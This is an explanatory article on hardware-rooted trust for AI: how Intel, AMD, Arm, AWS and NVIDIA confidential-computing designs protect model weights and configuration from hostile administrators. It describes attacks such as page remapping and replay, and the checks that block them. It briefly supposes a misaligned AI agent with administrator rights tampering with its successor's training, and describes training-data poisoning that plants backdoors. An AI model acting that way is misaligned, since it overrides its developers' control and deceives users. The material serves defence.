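# Hardware-Rooted Trust for AI Systems: Protected Processors and Tamper-Resistant Modules as Defences Against Unauthorised Modification

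## What is being protected, and from whom

Hardware-rooted trust is a set of techniques that protect software and data using secrets and checks built into a chip, so the protection does not depend on whoever runs the computer. In an artificial intelligence system, the two things to protect are the model's weights and its configuration. The *weights* are the learned numbers, hundreds of billions of them in large models, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The *configuration* is everything else that fixes a deployed model's behaviour: the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation), the sampling settings, the input and output filters, and the code that serves the answers.

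On an ordinary server all of this is plain data, which an administrator can read and overwrite. Administrators work through *privileged software*, which has full rights over the machine. This software includes the operating system, the firmware (low-level code that starts and controls the hardware), the administrators' own tools and the *hypervisor*, which creates and runs virtual machines. Hardware-rooted trust is meant to let administrators keep operating the server without being able to read or change what runs on it.

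Security engineers divide protection into confidentiality (nobody reads what they should not), integrity (nobody changes it without permission) and availability (it keeps working). An attack can violate one without violating the others. Copying a model's weights violates confidentiality but leaves the model unchanged, so its integrity is intact. An administrator who rewrites the system prompt without permission violates integrity without stealing anything. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that markets already take care of availability, because outages cost money, and that work on weight theft has begun to address confidentiality, but they think integrity has no comparable framework.

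Hardware protections do little for availability. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, acknowledges that anyone who controls the host or has physical access to the machine can turn it off. The realistic aim is to prevent a hostile administrator from doing much more than that.

### From the signed file to the graphics processor

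Suppose a developer wants a trained model to reach a server in somebody else's data centre unchanged. The developer first applies a *hash* to the model file. A hash is a function that reduces a file of any length to a short string of fixed length, called a digest. Changing a single weight changes the digest. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) gives the two properties that matter, which are that it is hard to find two inputs with the same digest or an input that produces a given digest.

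The developer then creates a *digital signature* by combining the digest with a private key that it keeps secret, and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can recompute the digest from the file they received and confirm that the holder of the private key signed that digest.

A signature does not hide the data it signs, so the developer keeps the weights secret with *symmetric encryption*, in which one secret key both scrambles the data and restores it. Anyone who obtains that key can read the weights. They can also encrypt an altered version, which the server will decrypt normally unless another check catches it.

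The file now travels to a model hub (a site that distributes models) and on to the operator's storage. Gan and Ghodsi consider an attacker who intercepts it on the way, one who tampers with it on the user's storage and one who takes over the hub. A signature exposes all three if somebody checks it, which is not a safe assumption. *BadNets* (2017), an early paper on hidden behaviour in shared models, describes a public model whose posted hash had changed once, and neither value matched the file on offer. The researchers guessed that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. They may well have been right, but a substituted file would have caused the same mismatch.

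When the service starts, the server reads the file from disk into host memory, the working memory attached to the central processor (CPU). The check normally takes place there. The server then copies the weights over PCIe, the connection between the CPU and add-on devices, into the separate memory of the graphics processor (GPU), which does the model's arithmetic. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that someone with access to this connection or to GPU memory can alter the weights after they pass the check and before the GPU uses them. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

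The weights remain exposed for as long as the service runs. For speed, serving frameworks keep them in large, contiguous regions of GPU memory and read them in a predictable order. *CloakLM* (2026) describes this layout as useful to thieves, who need not break any trusted software if they can reach the underlying hardware or the network that connects it. The paper is about copying weights, but the same layout also makes them easy to find for an attacker who wants to modify them.

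Checking the weights continually would help, but each check is slow. Gan and Ghodsi report up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which at 1.6 billion parameters is a small model today. Spoczynski and Melara give several minutes for a 100 GB model on a CPU and tens of minutes for one approaching a terabyte. Those figures are plausible because Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, measured a little over 300 MiB per second for a tool that checks model files before loading, and at that rate 100 GB takes about five minutes. The delay tempts operators to check once and store the result, which is no longer valid if anyone changes the weights afterwards. Some systems also load weights straight from storage into the GPU, bypassing the CPU, so a CPU-based check misses them.

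Both teams propose hashing on the GPU itself. That narrows the gap, but Gan and Ghodsi assume that the party running the check is secure, and Spoczynski and Melara list hardware backing for theirs as a future capability.

Configuration is even easier to change, and a signature on the weights does not cover it. A model file can stay identical to the last byte while the software around it changes. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne) addresses this by recording the versions of selected software packages alongside the file's digest and checking them before the model loads. Package versions do not cover all of a chatbot's configuration, however. An administrator with a text editor and no knowledge of machine learning can change what every user receives by editing the system prompt or switching off a filter, and the digest of the weights stays the same.

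### Why software cannot vouch for itself

A program on the server that checks everything, including configuration, can be defeated by an attacker who controls the operating system. The program reads the files it hashes through the operating system, so the attacker can supply the approved file to the checker and a different one to the program that serves the model. The attacker can also replace the public key used in the comparison, patch the checker in memory so that every comparison succeeds, or install a substitute that only prints "verified". A second program that monitors the first is vulnerable to the same attacks because it runs on the same operating system.

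The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) states that "security is only as strong as the layers below it" and concludes that protection belongs in the silicon. The argument holds even though the consortium is an industry group that promotes such hardware.

Existing software was also designed with different attackers in mind. Reshetova and Bilbao explain in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that Linux developers traditionally planned for attacks from ordinary user programs and from a limited set of external attackers who reach the system through the network or a port such as USB. They did not plan for a hostile hypervisor underneath the operating system. According to ANSSI, an operating system designed this way trusts its hardware, so it needs extra hardening before it can run on a host that may be untrustworthy.

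A chain of checks ends at the *root of trust*, a component that nothing else on the machine checks. It is usually a key or a piece of code that the manufacturer fixes in the chip. The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. "Trusted" here means relied upon, whether or not the component deserves it. For an ordinary cloud server, ANSSI includes in this base the hardware, the host's operating system and hypervisor, and the customer's own operating system and software. Hardware-rooted trust is meant to reduce it to the chip, its firmware and the software the customer chose. ANSSI adds that, in practice, cloud providers often add their own code to the customer's part.

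Three kinds of device recur in this field.

- A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area of a processor whose code and data the hardware shields from privileged software by isolating its memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium asks for some assurance that outsiders can neither read the data in use there nor alter the data or the code.
- A *hardware security module* (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them, for example to sign a model, without releasing them. An intruder on the attached server may manage to send it files to sign, but should not be able to carry the key away.
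- A *trusted platform module* (TPM) is a small security chip that records what software a computer booted and can sign that record. It protects its own keys, but cannot by itself guarantee that the data it receives are correct.

Only the trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a model while it runs. Encryption has long protected data in storage and on the network, but *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a server must decrypt the weights to compute with them, which leaves them exposed.

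### The attackers

An outside intruder starts with a stolen password or a software flaw and works up to administrator rights. The intruder then has the same access to the machine as the real administrator. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to attack a model's integrity, since they have the motive, the money and a record of sabotage.

A rogue employee already has access rights. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, who sabotaged the firm's internal models. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Protected hardware is poorly suited to stopping them, because an executive with the authority to approve a new model has no need to tamper with the old one.

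When a company runs its model in the cloud, the cloud operator owns the server. According to ANSSI, a malicious administrator there can modify an unprotected workload before it starts and read or write its memory while it runs. Another customer on the same server is a weaker threat, because that customer must first break out of a virtual machine.

A technician with physical access can bypass the software and attack the memory modules and the wiring between components. Sources differ on how much protection is intended against such attacks. In 2022, the Confidential Computing Consortium counted basic physical attacks as in scope, such as monitoring a bus or plugging a malicious device into a port, and excluded only long or invasive ones. ANSSI states that chip vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets. The Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) states that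 the technology does not stop every physical attack and depends partly on the security of the building.

This matters a great deal to a customer who distrusts the cloud company itself, because the company employs the technicians. ANSSI concludes that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises customers worried about such attacks to choose a provider they trust or to run their own hardware on premises they secure themselves. ANSSI still recommends the technology as an extra layer of protection because it makes several kinds of attack harder.

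An AI agent with administrator rights can do whatever a human administrator can. Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned agents among the attackers they consider, giving the example of a model that tampers with its successor's training.

Hardware-rooted trust does not protect against the chip's manufacturer, or anyone able to coerce it or copy its keys, because the manufacturer supplies the root of trust.

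### An approved model need not be a safe one

Hardware can verify that a model is the approved one, but not that the approved model is safe.

Banerjee and Aarne rank direct tampering with finished weights below the poisoning of training data. They argue that zeroed weights are easy to see, and that random noise makes the model's error jump compared with copies saved during training. This is convincing for crude damage, but much less so for a careful edit that leaves ordinary performance unchanged. They do take seriously the *model swap*, in which an attacker trains a compromised model separately and replaces the real one with it. They propose digests and signatures at each stage of development, and hardware can make those checks much harder to fake.

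None of these protections stops data poisoning. An attacker plants documents in public data, and the developer unknowingly trains on them. This gives the model a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The developer's tests do not contain the trigger, so the model passes and the developer signs it. Every later check correctly confirms that the server is running the signed model, which is the poisoned one. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

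The software around the model has the same weakness. The Confidential Computing Consortium says that a TEE does not protect against flaws in the code inside it. Remote attestation, in which the hardware sends a remote party a signed report of what software is running, mostly describes the state at launch, so it does not show a later break-in. Even an attestation that the model is the approved one shows only what the server loaded.

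*BadNets* treated the two problems separately in 2017, recommending signatures for shared models and research into detecting backdoors, which it expected to be difficult. Signatures are useful even without backdoor detection, because a safety test applies to one set of weights in one configuration. If an administrator quietly changes either, the test result no longer describes the system users are talking to.

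Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the hardware provides the intended protection. Formal analysis can rule out whole classes of attack, but only for the design as modelled. Performance measurements show the performance overhead, not security. A successful laboratory attack proves that the tested hardware has a weakness, but not that anyone has exploited it. Audits of working services record what reviewers found in one version, and incident reports show what attackers have done, but only where someone noticed and published it. Expert judgement can cover devices that nobody has built yet, but the experts sometimes have an interest in the conclusions. Gekker and colleagues, for example, disclose that some of their recommendations could expand the market for services that the lead author's employer sells.

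## How processors isolate a workload from the software that runs the machine

A hypervisor can read or change anything in an ordinary virtual machine because it controls where that machine's memory is stored. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into real addresses in the memory chips using *page tables*, lists that give the actual location of each block of memory, or page. A page is usually 4 KB, so 100 GB of weights fill about 24 million of them.

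In a virtual machine, address translation has two stages. The operating system inside the machine, called the *guest*, keeps a table that turns a virtual address into a guest physical address. The hypervisor keeps a second table, which the guest cannot see, that turns the guest physical address into a real location in memory.

Cloud companies need the second table for ordinary work, such as moving idle pages to disk or shifting a virtual machine to another server. A malicious administrator can use it to map the guest's page into the hypervisor's own address space and overwrite the weights there, or to point the guest's address at a different page. In the second case, the serving software reads a layer of weights from the usual address and receives whatever the administrator put in the substitute page.

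### Why encryption is not enough

Encrypting each virtual machine's memory stops the administrator from reading it. According to AMD's white paper *SEV-SNP: Strengthening VM Isolation with Integrity Protection and More* (2020), in 2016 the company introduced Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which gave each virtual machine its own encryption key. The hardware encrypts data on its way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back, so a hypervisor that reads a virtual machine's memory gets only encrypted data. A 2017 extension also encrypted the contents of the processor's registers whenever control passed to the hypervisor.

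An administrator without the key cannot write weights of their choosing into such a page, but can still damage it, because overwritten ciphertext decrypts to unpredictable values. Intel's memory encryption works in 16-byte blocks, so overwriting one block would ruin eight two-byte weights. The administrator can also save an encrypted page and put it back later, which is known as a *replay attack*. The old copy still decrypts correctly, so if the page held the system prompt, the model would go back to following an earlier version without any sign of a problem.

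AMD says that its first two versions suited a hypervisor that was "benign but vulnerable", meaning one that might contain flaws but was not trying to attack its guests. Slides from AMD (2022) list remapping, replay and silent corruption as attacks that remained possible while the host controlled the second page table. Preventing these attacks requires a record of who owns each page, stored where the hypervisor cannot alter it. All the major processor designs keep such a record, but they differ in what maintains it.

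The descriptions below come largely from the vendors and state what the designs are intended to do. In its paper, AMD tells readers to treat each description as a goal rather than a guarantee.

### Enclaves in Intel SGX

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which first appeared in 2015, protect part of a single program. The protected part is called an *enclave*. The operating system still decides when the enclave runs and how much memory it gets, but the processor blocks all outside code, including the operating system and the hypervisor, from reading or writing the enclave's pages.

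These pages sit in a reserved region of memory. Intel's *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that current servers encrypt this region with a dedicated key. The processor also keeps a table of which enclave owns each page and the address where it belongs, so an operating system that exchanges two pages triggers a fault. As the operating system loads the enclave, the processor hashes the initial pages together with their positions and permissions. The resulting digest, called the enclave's launch *measurement*, identifies exactly what was loaded.

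The trusted computing base consists only of the processor, its internal code and whatever the developer put inside the enclave. However, a modern AI service is hard to fit into an enclave. Developers normally have to split their program into a protected and an unprotected part. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) attributes SGX's slow adoption to complex development, limited software compatibility and reduced performance.

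Intel first sold SGX in personal computers and then in single-processor servers. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) describes what Intel added for servers with several processors after cloud providers became interested in SGX. Intel has dropped SGX from newer desktop chips but keeps it in its Xeon server line.

### Confidential virtual machines in Intel TDX

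A *confidential virtual machine* puts the whole guest, including its operating system, inside the protected area, so existing serving software can run with few changes. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues) describes as an extension of fourth-generation Xeon server processors.

The main component is the *TDX module*, software that Intel signs. It runs in a special processor mode, from a region of memory that no other software or device can access. The hypervisor still allocates memory and schedules each virtual machine, but it has to call the module to create a protected machine, start it or change its private memory.

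The module gives each virtual machine its own encryption key, which the processor generates and never exposes to software. Spare bits at the top of a memory address specify which key the hardware uses. If the hypervisor puts the number of a private key into an address, the processor raises a fault.

Intel's white paper on TDX describes two page tables for each protected virtual machine. The hypervisor controls the table for shared memory, which is used for network and disk traffic. The processor encrypts the table for private memory with the virtual machine's own key, and only the TDX module can edit that table. The module also keeps an ownership table for physical pages, which prevents a page from appearing in two protected machines or at two addresses in one.

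Intel offers two levels of integrity checking for the contents of memory. The simpler one, *logical integrity*, keeps one ownership bit for every 64 bytes, which records whether the last write used a private key. If the hypervisor overwrites a full 64-byte line of a guest's memory, the hardware allows the write but clears the bit. The guest's next read of that line then produces an error, and the virtual machine shuts down.

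*Cryptographic integrity* adds a 28-bit authentication code, a tag that the hardware computes with a secret key from the encrypted data and its address. A random change would pass this check about once in 268 million (2²⁸) attempts, and a failed check ends the virtual machine. The tag is stored in memory bits that would otherwise help correct errors, so it uses no extra bandwidth, but the server can repair fewer memory faults.

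According to Intel, both modes protect integrity against software attacks. Logical integrity gives no protection against physical attacks, and cryptographic integrity gives only partial protection. Neither mode detects when someone uses physical access to restore an old copy of memory. The white paper describes cryptographic integrity as the default, but a cloud company can choose logical integrity instead. A customer who worries about technicians as well as administrators therefore needs to know which mode a TDX machine uses.

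The ownership bit also keeps the hypervisor from seeing a private page's ciphertext. If the hypervisor reads the page through a shared key, the hardware returns a fixed pattern instead. Intel's encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext under the same key, so an observer who sees the ciphertext repeatedly could work out when a value changes or returns, and could eventually build a dictionary of values.

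At launch, the TDX module hashes the virtual machine's first pages, and information about them, into a measurement register. The guest can add measurements of software it loads later to other registers. The trusted computing base contains the processor, the TDX module, the Intel code that loads the module, the SGX enclave that signs the attestation reports, and everything in the guest. Intel publishes the module's source code, so outsiders can at least inspect the code that separates the guest from the hypervisor.

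### AMD SEV-SNP and the Reverse Map Table

In AMD's current design, SEV-SNP (SNP stands for Secure Nested Paging), the hypervisor still controls the second page table. The processor checks the result of each translation against a separate record, the *Reverse Map Table*.

The table has one entry for every 4 KB page of memory that virtual machines may use. Each entry records the page's owner, which can be the hypervisor, a particular virtual machine or the *AMD Secure Processor*, a small separate processor on the same chip. If a virtual machine owns the page, the entry also records the guest address where the page belongs and whether the virtual machine has accepted it. Only the owner can write to a page. Software can change the table only through special instructions, which enforce the rules.

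After translating an address, the processor checks the table and caches the result so that it does not repeat the lookup at every access. AMD's design goal is that when a virtual machine reads a private page, it must either get the value it last wrote there or receive an error.

AMD does not apply the check to the hypervisor's reads, because it relies on encryption to protect the contents. In the 2020 design, the hypervisor can therefore still copy a guest's ciphertext, which TDX prevents.

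A launch begins with an unencrypted image that contains the guest's boot code and should contain no secrets. The hypervisor has the Secure Processor install the image's memory pages. The Secure Processor hashes the pages' contents, their types and the guest addresses where they go to produce the *launch digest*. The hash includes the addresses because the same pages in a different arrangement could behave differently. The customer can also supply a signed block with the expected digest, and the Secure Processor attaches this block only to a virtual machine whose launch digest matches.

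The trusted computing base contains the chip, the Secure Processor with its firmware, the processor's updatable internal code and the guest. It excludes the server's boot firmware, the hypervisor, the device drivers and attached devices. If the customer allows the virtual machine to move between servers, the trusted computing base also includes the *migration agent*, which decides where the virtual machine may go.

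The Secure Processor also has to set up the Reverse Map Table before the table can protect anything. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) describes a flaw in that step.

### An attempt to swap a page of weights

Suppose guest address A holds part of a layer of weights, which the server stores in physical page X. An administrator who controls the hypervisor wants the model to use page Y instead. On SEV-SNP, following an example in AMD's paper, the attempt goes like this:

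1. When the guest starts, it accepts the page at address A with an instruction called PVALIDATE. The hardware sets the "validated" bit in the table entry for X.
2. The administrator tries to overwrite X directly. The table lists the guest as the owner, so the processor raises a fault.
3. The administrator edits the hypervisor's page table so that A leads to Y. Y still belongs to the hypervisor, so the guest's next access to A fails the ownership check.
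4. The administrator assigns Y to the guest at address A, using the instruction that exists for this purpose. The hardware clears the "validated" bit for Y as part of the same operation.
5. The guest reads A. The translation leads to Y, the processor finds the bit clear and raises an exception instead of returning data.
6. The guest has already accepted a page at A, so the exception means that the hypervisor has interfered. The guest can shut itself down.

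The administrator might try to swap two pages that the guest already owns, for example to put one layer's weights where another's belong. Both pages have the right owner and have their bit set, but the swap fails because each table entry also records the page's guest address, and the addresses no longer match.

Step 6 depends on the guest's software. If the guest responded to the exception by accepting the new page, the administrator could switch A between X and Y, and the guest would see only some of the data it had written. AMD requires guests never to validate the same address twice. A guest can easily follow this rule by validating all memory at start-up and refusing any later request. AMD's *SEV-SNP Overview* says that security depends on a combination of hardware and guest software.

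On TDX, the administrator cannot edit the private page table. The TDX module rejects any request that would break its ownership rules, and it resets each newly added page to a known state before the guest first uses it. If the administrator overwrites X through the hypervisor, the guest's next read of X causes an error that ends the virtual machine. With either design, the attacker can crash the service but cannot make it run on different weights.

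Hosts still have legitimate reasons to move pages. When a host moves a guest's page to disk under SEV-SNP, the Secure Processor stores an authentication tag and the page's guest address in memory that the hypervisor cannot write to. The processor restores the page only if its contents are unchanged and it returns to the same guest address.

### Arm CCA and AWS Nitro Enclaves

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) also protects whole virtual machines, which Arm calls *realms*. It divides physical memory among four "worlds", one each for ordinary software, Arm's older secure services, realms and the most privileged firmware. A *Granule Protection Table* records which world each page belongs to, and the processor checks the table at every access. The hypervisor runs in the ordinary world, so it cannot read or write realm memory.

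The table separates only worlds. The Realm Management Monitor, a small piece of software, separates realms from one another by maintaining their page tables at the hypervisor's request, much as the TDX module does for Intel. The monitor also measures each realm's initial contents. Realm memory is encrypted outside the chip, and an optional extension gives every realm its own key. The trusted computing base contains the processor, its most privileged firmware, the monitor and the guest. Arm licenses its designs to companies that build the chips, so a customer also relies on the chip maker's choices, including how strongly the chip protects external memory.

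Amazon Web Services (AWS) takes a different approach with Nitro Enclaves. A customer gives up some of the processor cores and memory of a rented virtual server, and AWS's hypervisor uses them to run a second, isolated virtual machine. This enclave has no disk, network connection or way to log in, and it communicates only through a local channel to the original server. Separate circuit boards, called Nitro cards, handle networking and storage for the host, so the hypervisor can stay small.

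In the AWS system, the hypervisor keeps other software out of the enclave, rather than a page-ownership table in the processor. The enclave design does not include memory encryption, which depends on the server's processor. At launch, the system measures the enclave's image, including its kernel and application, so that the customer can confirm that the intended software is running.

Nitro Enclaves protect a model well against the customer's own administrators and against an intruder who takes over the customer's server. AWS remains in the trusted computing base, because it wrote the hypervisor, designed the cards and operates both. A customer who wants protection from the cloud company needs one of the processor-based designs, and still has to consider the company's physical access.

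| Design | What it isolates | Memory encryption | Protection of integrity against host software | Measured at launch | Trusted, besides the code inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | A separate key for enclave memory | Hardware table of page owners and addresses | Initial pages, positions and permissions | Processor and its internal code |
| Intel TDX | Virtual machine | One key per machine | Private page tables and ownership bit, with a 28-bit tag in one mode | Initial pages and information about them | Processor, TDX module and its loader |
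| AMD SEV-SNP | Virtual machine | One key per machine | Reverse Map Table and page validation | Initial pages, guest addresses and page types | Processor, Secure Processor and firmware |
| Arm CCA | Virtual machine | Realm memory, with one key per realm as an option | Granule Protection Table and page tables kept by the monitor | Initial contents of the realm | Processor, privileged firmware and monitor |
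| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Virtual machine split off from a customer's server | Depends on the server's processor | Isolation by AWS's hypervisor | Enclave image | AWS's hypervisor, Nitro cards and AWS as operator |

### What the guest has to do for itself

The launch measurement usually covers the boot code but not the model. Weights of 100 GB normally arrive later, from a disk or over the network, both of which are outside the protection. AMD recommends full disk encryption for this reason. To prevent substitution, the measured software has to copy the weights into private memory and check their digest or signature there before using them. The check is then much harder to defeat than on an ordinary server, because the hypervisor can't change the checker, the expected digest or the copy that has passed. The measured software has to check the system prompt and the filters in the same way.

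All other traffic also passes through shared memory, which the hypervisor can read and alter, so the guest has to encrypt and authenticate its connections as it would on a hostile network. These designs protect only the central processor and its memory, so the graphics processor needs separate protection.

The hypervisor also supplies some of the information a guest receives about its hardware, and this information can be false. In AMD's example, the hypervisor understates the size of the area in which the processor saves its state, so the guest sets aside too little memory and the processor writes past the end of it. SEV-SNP can have the Secure Processor check such information and can restrict when the hypervisor may interrupt the guest, but both protections are optional.

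Bugs in the serving code are a bigger gap, because no TEE protects against them. If a user's request exploits a flaw in the web server and runs code inside the virtual machine, that code can overwrite the weights. The hardware allows this because the virtual machine is writing to its own memory. A full operating system with a model server on top can contain many such flaws.

Administrators may also have legitimate access to a protected workload. Many companies manage their services with Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises software across many servers. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine, with the powers of its most privileged user. The virtual machine itself accepts the command, so no hardware check fails. Their system withholds decryption keys until it has verified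 the individual application, and disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the application's memory. A simpler precaution is to build the virtual machine without any remote login.

An optional SEV-SNP feature could limit the damage done by an intruder inside the guest. It lets the guest divide itself into four privilege levels and set different permissions for each page at each level. A small program at the highest level could load and check the weights, then let the main operating system read those pages but not write to them. An intruder who took over the main operating system could still change the model's answers before they left the guest, but would also have to compromise the small program to change the weights in memory.

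*Side channels* are ways of learning secrets indirectly, for instance from the timing of memory accesses. AMD leaves it to the guest's programmers to defend against several of them, and Intel advises developers on how to write code that reveals less. Side channels mainly threaten confidentiality, but a signing key leaked this way could help an attacker pass off an altered model as genuine.

The host can still switch the machine off. AMD and Intel both exclude guest availability from their security aims because the hypervisor must be able to take back the processor at any time.

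## Extending the protection to GPUs, and its measured cost

A confidential virtual machine protects a model's weights only until the serving software copies them over PCIe to the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that on an ordinary server the host's administrators can read and write the GPU's memory and control registers.

*GPU confidential computing* extends the TEE to the graphics processor and its links to the CPU. NVIDIA introduced it with the Hopper generation and calls the H100, a Hopper chip, the first confidential computing GPU. The GPU's protection depends on a confidential virtual machine running on an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. For AMD, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends the SEV-SNP version because it defends against attacks on memory integrity.

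### How a GPU joins the protected area

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device key into each GPU. When the GPU starts, a small security processor inside it checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware, and each stage then checks the next. An administrator can write altered firmware to the card, but the GPU will not run it without a valid signature. The GPU also combines its secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign an attestation report.

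The virtual machine should verify this report before it sends the GPU anything valuable. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), in the full protected mode the driver accepts no work until the user or NVIDIA's verification software sets a "ready" flag. In the developers' debugging mode, the flag is already set. A GPU in that mode fails attestation, but an operator who skips the check could load a model onto it without full protection.

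Before this check, while the GPU is still starting up, the driver in the virtual machine and a processor on the GPU open a session using the *Security Protocol and Data Model* (SPDM), an industry standard that lets devices authenticate each other and agree on keys. The driver and the processor agree on a master secret and derive the session's other keys from it. Gu and colleagues list 44 of these derived keys on an H100, with different keys for different engines and for each direction of transfer.

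These keys protect data on its way through a *bounce buffer*, an area of ordinary memory that the virtual machine and the GPU share. The GPU needs this buffer because the processor doesn't let devices read a confidential virtual machine's private memory. To move a block of weights, software in the virtual machine encrypts it in private memory, adds an authentication tag and puts the result in the bounce buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the block, checks the tag and decrypts the weights into the *compute protected region*, which takes up most of the GPU's memory.

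The hypervisor can read and overwrite the bounce buffer, but the data there is encrypted, and if the hypervisor changes a block, the tag no longer matches. Replaying an old block fails too, because both sides advance a counter after each transfer and the counter's value is part of the encryption. According to NVIDIA's release notes, transfers fail if an H100 uses up its counter values before the keys change, which crashes the application but does not expose the data.

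Finally, a firewall on the GPU blocks the host from the compute protected region and from most control registers. Together, these measures fix the weakness of checking weights in host memory and then copying them to an unprotected GPU. An intruder inside the virtual machine can still change the weights, whether they are on the GPU or in CPU memory.

### An outside inspection of the H100

NVIDIA publishes overviews of this system but few specifications, and much of the software is closed-source. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed the design from patents, talks and forum posts, and checked their account against a running machine. They attached one H100 to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server with SEV-SNP, and modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers and a standard encryption library to record what passed between the software and the GPU.

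To test the firewall, the researchers wrote a program that acts as a hostile host and reads the GPU's entire 16 MB register window, four bytes at a time. Turning protection on cut the share of reads that returned a value other than zero or an error code from about 8% to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations. NVIDIA does not document what most registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether the ones still visible are harmless. They asked the company to explain why each needs to stay visible.

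They also identified six paths by which data travel between the virtual machine and the GPU, and found weaknesses of varying seriousness in five.

- **Commands to the GPU's system processor.** The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves the queue's bookkeeping in plain view, including the pointers that mark which command comes next. A hostile host could change these pointers to reorder, repeat or skip commands.
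- **Small memory transfers.** The contents were protected, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so an observer could estimate their size.
- **Reports of memory faults.** The GPU encrypts the reports. The host can see a pointer that moves whenever a fault occurs, which the researchers consider a low risk.
- **Shared memory management.** One command queue sits unprotected in shared memory. An attacker might redirect the GPU to a forged list of commands, but the GPU checks a signature on the commands and should reject the forgery.
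- **Wiping of freed memory.** The driver signs its commands to erase GPU memory, but the signals that report completion have no protection. A host could forge one.

None of these findings let the researchers read or alter a model's weights, and they did not demonstrate an attack that changed a model's answers. The command pointers matter most for integrity because they affect what the GPU does. The researchers recommend encrypting the bookkeeping as well and reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

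The sixth path belongs to CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, and carries the weights, the program code and the users' data. It is the one path the researchers could not inspect, because the main CUDA components are closed. They saw CUDA fetch the expected keys and call the encryption library, but they describe their account of how it protects weights as "reasoned speculation". The best public analysis of the H100 therefore leaves its most important path unverified. The analysis also covers only the drivers they tested and excludes attackers who open the chip package to probe the memory inside.

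### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

Hopper GPUs exchange encrypted data with the CPU through bounce buffers, and Blackwell, the next generation, still did so in 2026. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a replacement in which the PCIe hardware encrypts the link, and the GPU reads the virtual machine's private memory directly. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it. Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for the system they tested.

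A model too large for one GPU has to be split across several, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Hopper's multi-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that join them, but it does not encrypt NVLink traffic. Someone who tampered with those connections could change the model's answers without touching its weights, although this would probably take physical access because the switches are assigned to the virtual machine.

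Blackwell adds encryption hardware to NVLink, but the software came later than the chip. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes still limited each confidential virtual machine to one Blackwell GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the B200 and B300 now support up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink.

NVIDIA's product page for the Rubin generation describes a single security domain that covers a whole rack, with 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections among them. NVIDIA calls this its first rack-scale trusted execution environment. It also offers a "bare-metal" option for AI developers who want to control dedicated machines themselves and keep the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. These descriptions are NVIDIA's own, without the kind of outside inspection that Gu and colleagues gave the H100.

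Sources disagree on whether GPUs encrypt their own memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) state in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the H100 does not and that Blackwell's B100 does, but they did not test a B100. Asad and Grunseid describe weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but their study measured speed and did not audit any security property.

NVIDIA's release notes state that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with memory chips outside the GPU, encrypts the GPU's traffic to that memory. Secondary sources claim that the B200 also encrypts its memory, but its entry in the release notes does not say so. On Rubin's product page, NVIDIA promises to protect memory but does not mention encryption.

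The firewall keeps the host's software out of GPU memory whether or not that memory is encrypted. Encryption would help against someone who probes the memory physically. Such probing is much harder on an H100 than on a card with separate memory chips, because the H100's memory sits in the same package as the processor. As with CPU memory, encryption alone would not reveal whether someone had altered the contents or restored an earlier version.

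| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the CPU | Encrypted transfers through bounce buffers | Bounce buffers in the systems tested so far | Part of one rack-wide domain, according to NVIDIA |
| Links between GPUs | No encryption in multi-GPU mode | Encryption for up to eight GPUs | One domain of 72 GPUs, according to NVIDIA |
| GPU memory | Firewall, no encryption | Firewall; encryption documented for the RTX PRO 6000, unconfirmed for the B200 | "Protected", with no explicit statement of encryption |

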